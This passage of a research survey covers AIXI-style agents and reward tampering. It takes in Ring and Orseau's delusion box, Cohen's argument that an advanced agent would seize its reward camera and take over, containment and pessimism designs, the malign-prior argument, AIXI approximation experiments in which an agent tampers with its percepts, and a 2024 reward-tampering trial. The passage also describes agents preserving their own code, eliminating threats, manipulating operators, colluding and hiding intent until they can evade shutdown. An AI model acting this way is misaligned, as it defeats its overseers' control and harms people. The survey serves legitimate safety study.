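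The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box works. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Even if honest work would earn the maximum reward in every world that has no box, not using it is worth at most $p\,\bar r+(1-p)$. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

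$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

which is about 0.71 for an agent that expects 0.6 from honest work.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. An agent with a delusion box can already give itself the maximum reward, so its only remaining risk is losing that ability. In a simplified case, the environment can replace the agent's code only with a "simpleton" program that sets the box to report zero reward forever. The best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to preserve its own code. The reinforcement-learning agent can fake the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, so it can still watch for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might find a safe state before blinding itself, by hiding, eliminating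 threats or negotiating.

They present these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", not as theorems. They also assume that the agent has already learned about the box, but an AIXI that has stopped exploring might never do so. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. Such an agent does what its designers specified, but the specification doesn't mention people, and the agent could learn a lot by experimenting on them.

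### The box and the camera

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent knows how to tamper. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, asked how an agent that is still learning about its goal would come to prefer tampering. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, illustrates the argument for general readers with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The example favours the designers because the box never makes a mistake.

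The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. The distal explanation is that reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal explanation is that it equals the number the camera sees. Both fit the data perfectly as long as the camera has had a clear view. The agent can tell them apart by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, which rules out the distal explanation. No experiment can rule out the proximal one, because the reward does arrive through the camera.

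After the test, the agent tries to keep the camera registering a 1 forever. It can always use more energy to reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person damages the camera, but people need the same energy to grow food.

Cohen sets out six assumptions behind this conclusion in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview.

| Assumption | What happens without it | A case where it may fail |
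|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about where reward comes from at least as well as a person would | It never considers the proximal explanation | A narrow task that a fixed routine can handle |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | It may have no wish to test the explanations | An agent designed to plan differently, such as a pessimistic one |
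| 3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the distal explanation | The test isn't worth making | A chess program, for which "winning gives reward" is far simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
| 4. Experiments are cheap | The test costs more reward than it could gain | An agent that cares only about the next few rewards |
| 5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of its reward | People switch it off when it tampers | An agent in sealed isolation |
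| 6. It can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win | People may be able to stop it | An agent no more capable than the people guarding it |

The third and fourth assumptions are matters of degree. Suppose that honest work yields a reward of 0.7 per step, that controlling the camera would yield 1, and that the test reduces reward by 0.3 once. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to the proximal explanation, the test raises expected reward by $0.3p$ in each later step, so the agent expects to recover this loss after $1/p$ steps. That is 10 steps if $p$ is one in ten, but a million if $p$ is one in a million. A strong enough bias against the proximal explanation therefore protects the camera from any agent that doesn't plan extremely far ahead.

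Designers might try to create that bias by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to signal that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent can revise the proximal explanation to "what the camera sees while nobody presses the button", which is slightly longer but fits just as well. Enough complications of this kind might make the proximal explanation too complex for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like to see research on whether they do.

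The first assumption is most plausible for agents that have to work out new tasks as they go. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to form theories early on about what each game rewards and then test them. Experiments are needed to find out whether training gives language models this kind of interest in reward.

Using other advanced agents as guards doesn't help if they also seek reward. A more capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. Cohen also considers pairing an agent that tries to raise the number with one that tries to lower it, but expects this to fail as soon as either gains an advantage. This part of the argument applies only to guards that themselves satisfy the first four assumptions.

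The fifth and sixth assumptions concern power in the real world, and a formal model of learning can't establish them. The argument is also hard to check on weaker systems. Cohen expects that an agent too weak to take over would avoid anything that looks bad, because people would shut it down. So if an agent doesn't tamper, it may have no interest in tampering, or it may just be unable to get away with it yet.

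### If reward is a message

One objection is that this agent misunderstands what reward is. A reward from a person is a message about what the person wants, and an agent learns nothing from a message it has forged. A waiter who doesn't know whether a customer wants tea or coffee can't find out by writing "tea" on the order slip. On this view, the right model is an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal but only the person knows what it is. The machine treats the person's behaviour, including any rewards, as evidence about the goal. Tampering would destroy that evidence, so the machine has a reason to protect the reward channel.

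The model also offers an answer to the wider problem of AIs resisting changes to their goals. As Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explains, an AI with the fixed goal of making paperclips won't let people reprogram it when they decide they want staples. If the AI were unsure of its goal, it would have a reason to listen to them.

Cohen's reply concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers people's goal from their behaviour and then pursues it. The agent sees this behaviour only as records on a machine. It could explain the records by supposing that people acted to bring about things they value, or that they acted to get human-like actions recorded on the machine, which their actions also reliably achieve. An agent that accepted the second explanation would seize the machine to keep such records coming. Cohen concedes that this explanation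 may start out less plausible than its counterpart in the camera example.

That concession brings the dispute back to the third assumption. The waiter already knows that order slips come from customers and that the customers' wishes are what count. An assistance game gives the machine the same knowledge by definition, because the person is one of the players. AIXI starts with only percepts and programs that might produce them, and its prior doesn't identify any part of those programs as a person. The objection describes a better agent to aim for, but building one still requires giving a general learner that knowledge in a way that later learning doesn't undo.

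### Short horizons and sealed rooms

Cohen encourages researchers to design agents that break at least one of the six assumptions. The simplest change is to make the agent myopic, so that it maximises reward only over, say, the next hour. It then has little time to regain the reward it loses by experimenting, and even less to take over the world. However, the time limit has to be secure. If the agent could break the clock in an hour and a half, it might stop the signal that ends its hour and go on collecting reward.

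A stronger version seals the agent in a room with a human operator, who asks it questions on a screen and rewards good answers. The episode ends before the door opens, so the agent gains no reward from effects outside the room. It can still learn from all its earlier episodes, even though it plans only to the end of the current one. The agent might manipulate the operator into giving undeserved reward, but Cohen thinks that the harm would stay within the room and that people could keep adjusting the system until it was useful. The protection depends on how well the room is engineered. The design also limits the agent's usefulness, because the agent can help the world only through what the operator understands and carries out.

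### Pessimism and a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) change how the agent plans. Their agent ranks its hypotheses about the world by weight and adds them to a set, heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeds a chosen share $\beta$ of the total. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across this set. With $\beta=0.95$, the agent is "95 per cent pessimistic".

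In the two-lever example, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.6 and the right lever always gives either 0 or 1. With 10 steps to go, AIXI tests the right lever. A pessimist that considers both possible worlds keeps pulling left, because that gives a total reward of 6, while testing the right lever gives 5.4 in the worst case. $\beta$ matters more if the world where the right lever gives 1 has weight 0.8. A pessimist with $\beta = 0.7$ then considers only that world and pulls right, while one with $\beta = 0.9$ considers both worlds and pulls left.

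Such an agent would discover very little by itself, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent randomly draws one world and one theory of the mentor's behaviour from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. The agent lets the mentor act if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every action has a worst-case value of zero.

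If the agent's hypotheses include the real world and the mentor's actual policy, then in the long run it earns at least as much as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The earlier agent Mentee has a similar guarantee. Pessimism adds a safety theorem about events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, and let $\mu_E$ be a world identical to the real one until $E$ happens, after which reward is zero for ever. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time, acting without the mentor, is at most

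$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the weight that the agent's prior gives to $\mu_E$. The designers don't have to describe $E$, or even think of it.

The proof reuses the idea behind the dogmatic prior, this time to make the agent safer. Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis, so evidence never lowers its weight relative to that hypothesis. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ stays in the set of worlds the agent considers. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

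The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. To keep the risk below 1 per cent when $\mu_E$ has a prior weight of one in a million, $1-\beta$ must be at most $10^{-8}$. If $\mu_E$ takes 100 bits to describe, $1-\beta$ must be around $10^{-32}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor lead for a long time first, so that the agent puts much more weight on the true environment by the time it starts acting. The theorem also requires that a program can recognise $E$ within the time and memory limits that define the agent's hypotheses. It doesn't protect against disasters that the mentor causes. Because the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, it is also reluctant to be the first to do something beneficial.

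A pessimistic agent can still behave differently from its mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so an observer could eventually tell the two apart. This is reassuring about the agent's usefulness, but it means designers can't use $\beta$ to set how closely the agent resembles a person.

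Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, and they cite earlier experiments in which planning for the very worst case did more harm than good. RAMBO, which Marc Rigter and colleagues developed independently, is a similar but more practical method. It uses one neural network to choose actions and another to make the predicted world as unfavourable as past data allow. Its developers tested it on learning from a fixed set of data. Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that a scaled-up version could plausibly be both safe and superhuman, but the precedent theorem covers only the ideal Bayesian agent.

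### Staying close to a trusted policy

Cohen would prefer that developers avoid all these designs and build only imitation learners, which predict what a person would do and then do it. No person has ever taken over the world, so an accurate imitator shouldn't either. But an imitator won't do much better than the people it imitates, which gives developers a reason to add some optimisation.

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed, is one way to do this. A quantiliser samples from the best fraction of the things a person might do, such as the best tenth. A more common method is KL regularisation, which subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward according to how far its policy departs from a trusted base policy. If the agent settles on an action that the base policy would take with probability $q$, the penalty is proportional to $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. This quantity is 1 bit for an action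 that the base policy takes half the time and infinite for one that it never takes.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) observed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all the leading language models of the time were trained with a penalty for departing from a base policy, which was a purely predictive model. They proved that this penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent if the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do.

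Cohen explains the intuition in the interview. Real situations are always at least slightly new, so a good predictor of a person's behaviour can't completely rule out actions that the person would never take. It might give each of many strange actions a probability of one in a million. The KL penalty for such an action is then about 20 bits rather than infinite, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. Quantilisers have the same weakness. Cohen thinks sampling from the best trillionth of an exact model of human behaviour would be very useful and unlikely to lead to a takeover. But with an uncertain model, a one-in-a-trillion selection can easily pick the strange actions, and the agent is in effect just optimising.

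The problem worsens as the agent gets better at finding rewarding actions that the predictor has failed to rule out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues judged the systems of 2024 too weak to show the failure exactly, but they fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the theory is plausibly relevant in practice.

They propose replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The new rule also excludes actions that the trusted person might not take. Cohen describes a similar imitation learner, which assigns probability only to actions it is confident a person would take. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is its chance of asking for another demonstration. People therefore have to be available to demonstrate, most often in unfamiliar situations where they may be least sure what to do.

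### Goals other than reward

The designs so far keep reward and restrict how the agent pursues it. Wyeth and Hutter cite the argument about reward channels as a reason to look for agents whose goals designers can specify, and their extension of AIXI accepts a utility function over whole histories. They prove that an optimal policy exists when the distant future has little effect on this function. Without that condition, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ is worth $1-1/t$. Waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing is worth nothing, so no policy is optimal.

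The theorem guarantees that the agent's goal is well defined, but not that it is safe. A history consists of actions and percepts, and an agent with a delusion box can fake its percepts. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, whose utility function was also based on its observations, used the box. The knowledge-seeking agent avoided it because of what its utility function measured. Designers using Wyeth and Hutter's framework still have to find a utility function that gives no credit for faked percepts.

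Bill Hibbard's approach defines utility over the agent's model of the world instead of over its raw inputs. Such an agent gains nothing from inputs it knows to be false. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but argues that agents with inaccurate models have simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because AIXI's designers would also have to identify the things they care about inside programs that the agent has found for itself.

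The choice between reading AIXI's missing probability as death or as ignorance can affect safety. Under the ignorance reading, Wyeth and Hutter fill the gap with the worst possible future. This gives the same values as the death reading if the lowest possible reward is zero, but the values can differ if it is higher. In their example, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction. Under the death reading, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3, compared with 1 for playing safe. Under the ignorance reading, it is worth 4/3, because the worst future after the interaction ends is a reward of 1 for ever. The agent would therefore keep taking the risk. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance by itself doesn't justify pessimism.

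### Simulated reasoners in the prior

All of these agents rely on their prior, and Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior might be "malign". Some short programs describe whole universes, and some of these might evolve intelligent life. Suppose a civilisation in one such universe, which Wyeth calls Adversaria, wants to influence other universes. It looks for a universe, Predictoria, where someone makes important decisions using the universal prior. It simulates Predictoria faithfully up to such a decision, then changes what happens next. The predictor can't tell whether it is in the real Predictoria or a simulation, so it has to give some weight to Adversaria's intervention. It might then act to please the simulators. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops the argument in more detail.

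The argument depends on program lengths. Wei Dai supposes that both universes have the same laws of physics. A program for the real Predictoria needs those laws, its starting conditions and a pointer to the right planet. A program for a simulated Predictoria needs the same laws, Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to the right simulation. The simulation technology adds nothing to the length, because it develops as the program runs. If the two programs are about equally long and Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, the simulations together far outweigh the original. Adversaria can also abandon each simulation after interfering and start another from an untouched copy, so the combined weight needn't fall as Predictoria gets older.

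Wyeth at first rejected this, reasoning that if the universal prior gives significant weight to the simulation hypothesis, everybody else should too, and there is no attack. Adversaria also seemed to have no advantage in program length, because it too had to specify which planet to simulate.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth credits the change to conversations at an agent foundations conference, especially with Sam Eisenstat. The crucial point is that Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer. Under its prior, the data might come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a decision-maker's sensors. The Adversaria hypothesis avoids most of these bits because Adversaria's inhabitants are interested only in decision-makers. The argument then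 depends on whether the bits avoided exceed those needed to describe Adversaria's physics. Wyeth compares the mistake to arguing "I think, therefore God exists". People already know that anything making predictions about their universe is part of it, so they have no reason to share the prior's low probability that a predictor is inside a robot.

Wyeth now considers the argument plausible but still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice. The argument requires Adversaria to be simple, evolve intelligence fairly early, have enormous computing power and care a great deal about other universes. It also requires Predictoria to be computable and yet able to work out what Adversaria wants. The threat should also fade, because Adversaria needs moments to intervene that have short descriptions, and these eventually become rare. Only about 2,000 moments can have descriptions of 10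 bits or fewer, for example. But this could take many years, with the remaining suspicion concentrated around important decisions.

Critics also question whether the simulators could understand a predictor well enough to control it while using less computation than it does. In the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the reply to this objection is that problems usually have many algorithms of very different efficiency, so such gaps are common. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* holds that the worry doesn't depend much on Solomonoff induction.

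Nobody has turned any version of the argument into a theorem. If it is right, the proposed remedy of pessimism would make an agent more exposed to threats than AIXI, because a single hypothesis in its set that predicts punishment can rule out an action. If such threats ruled out every action, the agent would at least turn to its mentor.

Real systems could use only approximations of the universal prior, and the argument may not apply to those. A reader of Wyeth's post suggests considering only programs below a fixed length and running time, which would still limit total prediction errors. Another reader replies that restricting programs this way would probably also exclude accurate simulations of our universe. The search might then settle on an efficient predictor with goals of its own. Such a program could predict correctly for years and save its few permitted errors for when they mattered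 most.

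## Experiments with computable approximations of AIXI

AIXI*tl* is computable, but it would take far too long to choose an action in practice. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built what they called the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. Their program, MC-AIXI-CTW, predicts with a weighted mixture of hypotheses and plans by looking ahead, as AIXI does, but it uses versions of both methods that a workstation can run.

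### Suffix trees and sampled futures

Instead of predicting with all programs, as AIXI does, MC-AIXI-CTW uses suffix trees, which guess the next bit from the last few bits. A small tree might have one probability for the next bit after histories that end in 0, another after those that end in 01 and a third after those that end in 11. After the history 0, 1, 1, it uses the third. The tree learns each probability by counting which bits followed that ending before.

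There are 458,330 such trees that look back at most five bits, and MC-AIXI-CTW looked back between 32 and 96. Context-tree weighting averages over all the trees exactly without listing them. For each ending $s$, it calculates

$$P(s)=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{stop}}(s)+\tfrac12\,P(0s)\,P(1s)$$

$P_{\text{stop}}(s)$ is the probability that simple counting assigns to the bits that followed $s$, and $0s$ and $1s$ are the two endings one bit longer than $s$. A new bit affects only one branch, so the computation needed for an update grows with the depth of the trees, not with their number. Each node at less than the maximum depth halves a tree's starting weight, so small trees start with more weight, much as short programs do in Solomonoff induction.

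Planning must also be approximated. In the largest test game, the agent has four actions and receives 16-bit observations, so an exhaustive search four steps ahead would have about $5\times10^{21}$ branches, even ignoring the different rewards. Monte Carlo tree search instead samples a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures from the mixture. It favours actions that did well in earlier samples, but also tries some that it has rarely sampled. As the number of samples grows, its estimates converge to those of the exhaustive search.

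### Eight small games and Pacman

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine games without telling it the rules. For five of these games, the best possible average reward is easy to work out or appears in their paper.

| Game | Agent's score | Best possible | Steps of learning | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| find the third of four cells, blind | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
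| find the corner of a 4×4 grid, blind | 0.24 | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| listen for a tiger, then open the other door | 1.12 | about 1.08 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| poker with three cards | 0.06 | 0.056 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

The tiger score is slightly above the best expected score because luck affects the result over 5,000 test steps. Veness and colleagues also reported near-optimal play in a cheese maze, a harder version of the tiger game, and noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random. Noughts and crosses took 500,000 steps of learning.

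Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the benefit of planning. The opponent plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with it. The best strategy is to play scissors, which breaks even on average, until the opponent wins with rock, and then to play paper for a certain win. A quarter of all rounds are certain wins under this strategy, so the average score is 0.25 per round. A simpler planner, which tried each first action and then simulated random moves, scored 0.20 with the same learned model. In the harder tiger game, where the agent has to listen while seated and then stand up before opening a door, the simpler planner averaged −0.97 per step, compared with 3.97 for the full planner.

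The experiments ran on one computer with eight processor cores. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two rival learning algorithms, but it lacked one of AIXI's most appealing features. AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to increase its total reward over its whole horizon. MC-AIXI-CTW could look only 2 to 12 steps ahead, so its designers made it take random actions while it learned.

The ninth game was a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent could see only nearby walls and any food or ghosts in its line of sight, and could smell food a few squares away. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Nobody knows the best possible score. Veness and colleagues were optimistic because the agent improved with more experience and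 more search, but they thought it was unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. A suffix tree needs separate statistics for every relevant ending of the agent's history, and images would produce far too many of these endings.

### Universal agents in a ten-by-ten maze

The MC-AIXI-CTW experiments tested only one agent. The exploring and knowledge-seeking variants of AIXI existed only in proofs until Aslanides implemented them in a program that runs in a web browser, for the thesis *AIXIjs* (2017). Leike and Hutter supervised the thesis, and the three published the main comparisons in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017).

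Most of the experiments used a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. An agent could detect only whether the neighbouring tiles were walls. It lost 1 point of reward for each move, and one tile, which looked like any other, gave 100 points three times out of four. The agents had 200 steps, planned 6 steps ahead and sampled 600 futures per action. In the basic set-up, they knew the maze and had one hypothesis for each possible location of the reward tile. This is a far smaller class than the set of all programs, which AIXI considers, but broader classes soon become unmanageable. Even a 6 by 6 grid with two kinds of tile gives about 70 billion hypotheses.

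The dogmatic prior worked as Leike and Hutter had proved it would. Aslanides gave AIXI a strong initial belief that the tiles next to it were traps with a penalty of 5 per step for ever. The penalty for waiting in the corner was only 1 per step, so AIXI stayed there for the whole run, although the maze contained no traps.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, a long-run guarantee that AIXI lacks, but it did worse than AIXI in practice. In 50 runs, it never found the rewarding tile before step 50. It picks a location at random, goes there and waits for its whole planning horizon, although four steps without a reward are enough to rule a tile out with over 99 per cent confidence. If the location is more than a horizon away, its planner doesn't look far enough ahead to favour moving towards it. Asymptotic optimality doesn't guarantee good performance in the first 200 steps, which were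 the only ones that counted here.

Aslanides also compared three definitions of a knowledge-seeking agent. Two of them reward the agent for seeing things it considered improbable, and agents of these kinds watched a tile of random noise indefinitely. The third rewards the agent for reducing its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. This agent ignored the noise and, with a broader set of hypotheses about the maze, visited 98.8 per cent of the reachable tiles, against 86.9 and 72.7 per cent for the others. This matters for Ring and Orseau's suggestion of building general AI on knowledge-seeking, because definitions that agree in a deterministic world can produce very different behaviour in a noisy one.

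In the experiment most relevant to safety, one tile let the agent alter its own percepts so that every reward became the largest number the program could handle, about $10^{16}$. AIXI searched for the ordinary reward tile until the tampering tile came within its six-step horizon, then went straight to the tampering tile and did nothing useful afterwards. This is reward tampering in a running program, but it adds little to the theory. The agent's model apparently included the tile's effect from the start, as Ring and Orseau had assumed for the delusion box. The experiment didn't test Cohen's harder claim that an agent would learn this effect for itself.

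Some results reflect the planner more than the theory. An agent that knew where the reward tile was still scored below the optimum, because it wasted samples on plans such as left, right, left, right. The two agents that seek out noise earned more reward than AIXI in one test, and Aslanides could not explain why, even after giving AIXI's planner more samples. The experiments illustrate well how the agents differ, but they are weak evidence about how a capable approximation would behave.

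### The competition

By then deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, was handling much larger problems. DQN had learned to play dozens of Atari games from images of thousands of pixels, while MC-AIXI-CTW's hardest game supplied 16 bits per observation. In 2016, the year Aslanides finished the thesis, AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. David Silver, who had worked on MC-AIXI-CTW, co-authored the papers on DQN and AlphaGo. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, as MC-AIXI-CTW had, but it used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and it didn't have to learn the rules.

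Aslanides and colleagues attributed these successes largely to how deep networks scale, since a network with enough layers and experience learns useful abstract features by itself. They also noted that such systems assumed much simpler environments than AIXI does. This was a fair point about generality, but the AIXI approximations weren't general either, because in practice they had small, fixed sets of hypotheses. Aslanides concluded that context-tree weighting learned too slowly to be useful and that hand-built models didn't carry over to new environments. More computation would have let MC-AIXI-CTW search more deeply, but its suffix trees would still have modelled images poorly.

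### Networks trained on random programs

Later work used neural networks to approximate the prediction half of AIXI. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, Orseau and Veness, ran random programs and trained networks to predict each next symbol of the output.

The four-program example from the background section shows why this approximates Solomonoff induction. Suppose the training data come from those four programs, each drawn in proportion to its weight. Among the sequences that begin 0101, eight in nine continue with 0, so a network that minimises its prediction error must predict 0 with probability 8/9. This is the Bayesian answer, although the network never lists the programs or applies Bayes' rule. If the data came from all programs instead of four, and the network had unlimited data and could represent the result, it would make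 the same predictions as Solomonoff induction.

Because the experiment had to be finite, Grau-Moya and colleagues ran programs in a language with seven instructions for at most 1,000 steps and limited their output to 256 symbols. Only about one in 5,000 random programs printed anything irregular. They found a way of sampling that produced 137 times as many interesting programs, and proved that changing the sampling odds in this way still gives a universal prior, equivalent to choosing a different universal machine.

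The experiments compared five kinds of network, each trained in three sizes. The best performers were Transformers, the architecture behind language models, and LSTMs, an older design that carries memory from one symbol to the next. The main score was regret, the extra prediction loss compared with a predictor that knows the true source.

The most convincing result comes from data generated by random suffix trees, for which context-tree weighting is known to be the optimal predictor. The largest Transformer, with only six layers, matched it, and the largest LSTM came close. Larger networks also did better on a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers, and the largest Transformer was clearly the best.

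Nobody can compute the ideal loss on the output of random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper bound on Solomonoff induction's loss from a shortened version of the program behind each sequence. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound, and the larger ones beat it by more. But the bound is loose, partly because many other programs produce the same sequence, so the result doesn't show how close the networks came to the ideal. Training on random programs also helped the networks predict other data, though the gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks was small.

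The Transformers failed when the sequences grew from 256 symbols to 1,024, while the LSTMs handled the longer sequences best. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests that the cause may be an older method of encoding each symbol's position, which left the network untrained on positions beyond 256. If so, the failure comes from one design choice, not from Transformers in general. It is still a concern, because Solomonoff induction improves as a sequence gets longer.

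### What a small average error can hide

No trained network matches Solomonoff induction exactly. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* cites the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg's conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, asked what still holds when the approximation is good but not exact.

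Let $\eta$ be the extra loss, in bits, that a network incurs over a whole sequence compared with the ideal mixture, averaged over environments drawn from the prior. Li and Teng proved that its extra squared error is also of order $\eta$ on average. In a particular environment with prior weight $w$, however, the extra error can be as large as the order of

$$\frac{\eta}{w}$$

and for the universal prior this worst case does occur in infinitely many environments. Since $w$ is roughly $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the environment's complexity in bits, the possible error doubles with each extra bit.

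The proof constructs a predictor that matches the ideal one except after a particular opening sequence, which has probability one in a million under the mixture. After this opening, it guesses at random for the next 10,000 bits. Each random guess adds at most one bit to the loss, so the average loss rises by at most $10{,}000/1{,}000{,}000 = 0.01$ bits, too little for an ordinary test to detect. Yet in a world that always starts with that opening and follows a fixed rule, the predictor does no better than chance for those 10,000 steps. If that world has a prior weight of one in a million, the ideal predictor's total squared error is at most about 14, whereas this predictor's is about 5,000.

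This is the strongest of the recent results and the most relevant to safety, because it explains how a model can score very well on average and still fail badly in a rare situation. The result concerns the worst case, and there is no evidence that ordinary training tends to produce such predictors. Li and Teng also give a partial remedy. If no environment is more than $C$ times as common in use as in training, the total error is at most of order $\log C + C\eta$. Developers can therefore reduce the danger by adding training data for the important rare cases they can anticipate.

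### Are language models the best approximation of AIXI?

Some researchers who work on AIXI now say that language models approximate it. The case is good for the prediction half of AIXI. Developers first train a language model to minimise its loss on the next token (a word or part of a word) across very varied text, which is the same objective that Grau-Moya and colleagues used. They suggest that a model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt may be a sign of rough Solomonoff induction. Human text is also more useful training data than random programs because it contains the tasks people care about. However, the model's prior then comes from what people write and not from program length, so it is at best a universal prior for an unusual machine.

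Other arguments for the comparison are weaker. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) starts from the observation that a language model, including its pseudo-random choice of words, is a deterministic Turing machine, but the same is true of a chess program or a spreadsheet.

Language models resemble AIXI's planner much less than its predictor. AIXI computes the value of each action by searching through possible futures. A model trained only on text has no reward to maximise, and one trained further by reinforcement learning outputs actions directly, without any built-in search. It may plan in its written reasoning or inside the network, but its design does not require this. MC-AIXI-CTW combined a poor predictor with a recognisable version of AIXI's planner. Language models predict far better, but experiments are needed to find out what they do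 in place of AIXI's planning.

The comparison between language models and AIXI could be tested for both prediction and planning. For prediction, researchers could choose a few thousand short programs, calculate the exact Bayesian mixture over them, and compare it with a language model's probabilities on the programs' output. Solomonoff induction can use any universal machine, and the choice affects how much weight each program gets, so researchers should fit the programs' weights on half the sequences and check them on the rest. If no single set of weights matches the model's predictions, or if the weights don't fall as programs get longer, the comparison with Solomonoff induction is only loose.

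The two-lever example could test planning. Researchers could keep its rewards and probabilities fixed and vary the number of pulls remaining, since AIXI tests the right lever only if at least 7 remain. They could also vary the chance that the right lever gives a reward. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the threshold to 14 pulls, and raising it to 0.3 lowers the threshold to 4. A model that had only learned to try everything once would test the lever in every case. The problem would need to take an unfamiliar form, since current models can recognise a textbook exercise and calculate the answer. Passing would show that a model can plan like AIXI when someone states the goal, but not that it pursues reward without being asked.

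## Evidence from language models trained by reinforcement

An AIXI-like agent maximises reward because its designers defined it that way. Developers of language models do not specify what a model will pursue. They train a neural network with rewards and then have to find out what kind of system they have made. In 2026 researchers began to measure how far such systems aim at reward.

### What reward does during training

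In a typical training step, a language model writes several answers to one problem and a grader scores them. The grader may be another neural network or a set of unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code works. A training algorithm then uses the scores to adjust the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The model doesn't normally receive the scores as input, whereas AIXI receives its reward in every percept and chooses actions by predicting future rewards.

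Alex Turner's influential *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward shapes a network by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour, and that these needn't have anything to do with reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. Such an agent would choose the reward for eating pizza over the pizza itself. The argument applies to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, as the usual methods for language models do, but not to agents that predict reward and plan to get it. AIXI is an agent of the latter kind, so the argument doesn't challenge the theorems about it.

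Turner originally also argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, when a system has no concept of reward. That may be true of a robot that learns from scratch, but a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since dropped this part of the argument and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022.

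But Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser spontaneously. Turner would consider this refuted if a system trained that way chose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. Writing the expected answers into a program to pass its tests wouldn't count, because that is only an unintended way of doing the task. Turner's main evidence is a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model in ways that encouraged tampering, then gave it a chance to edit its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials.

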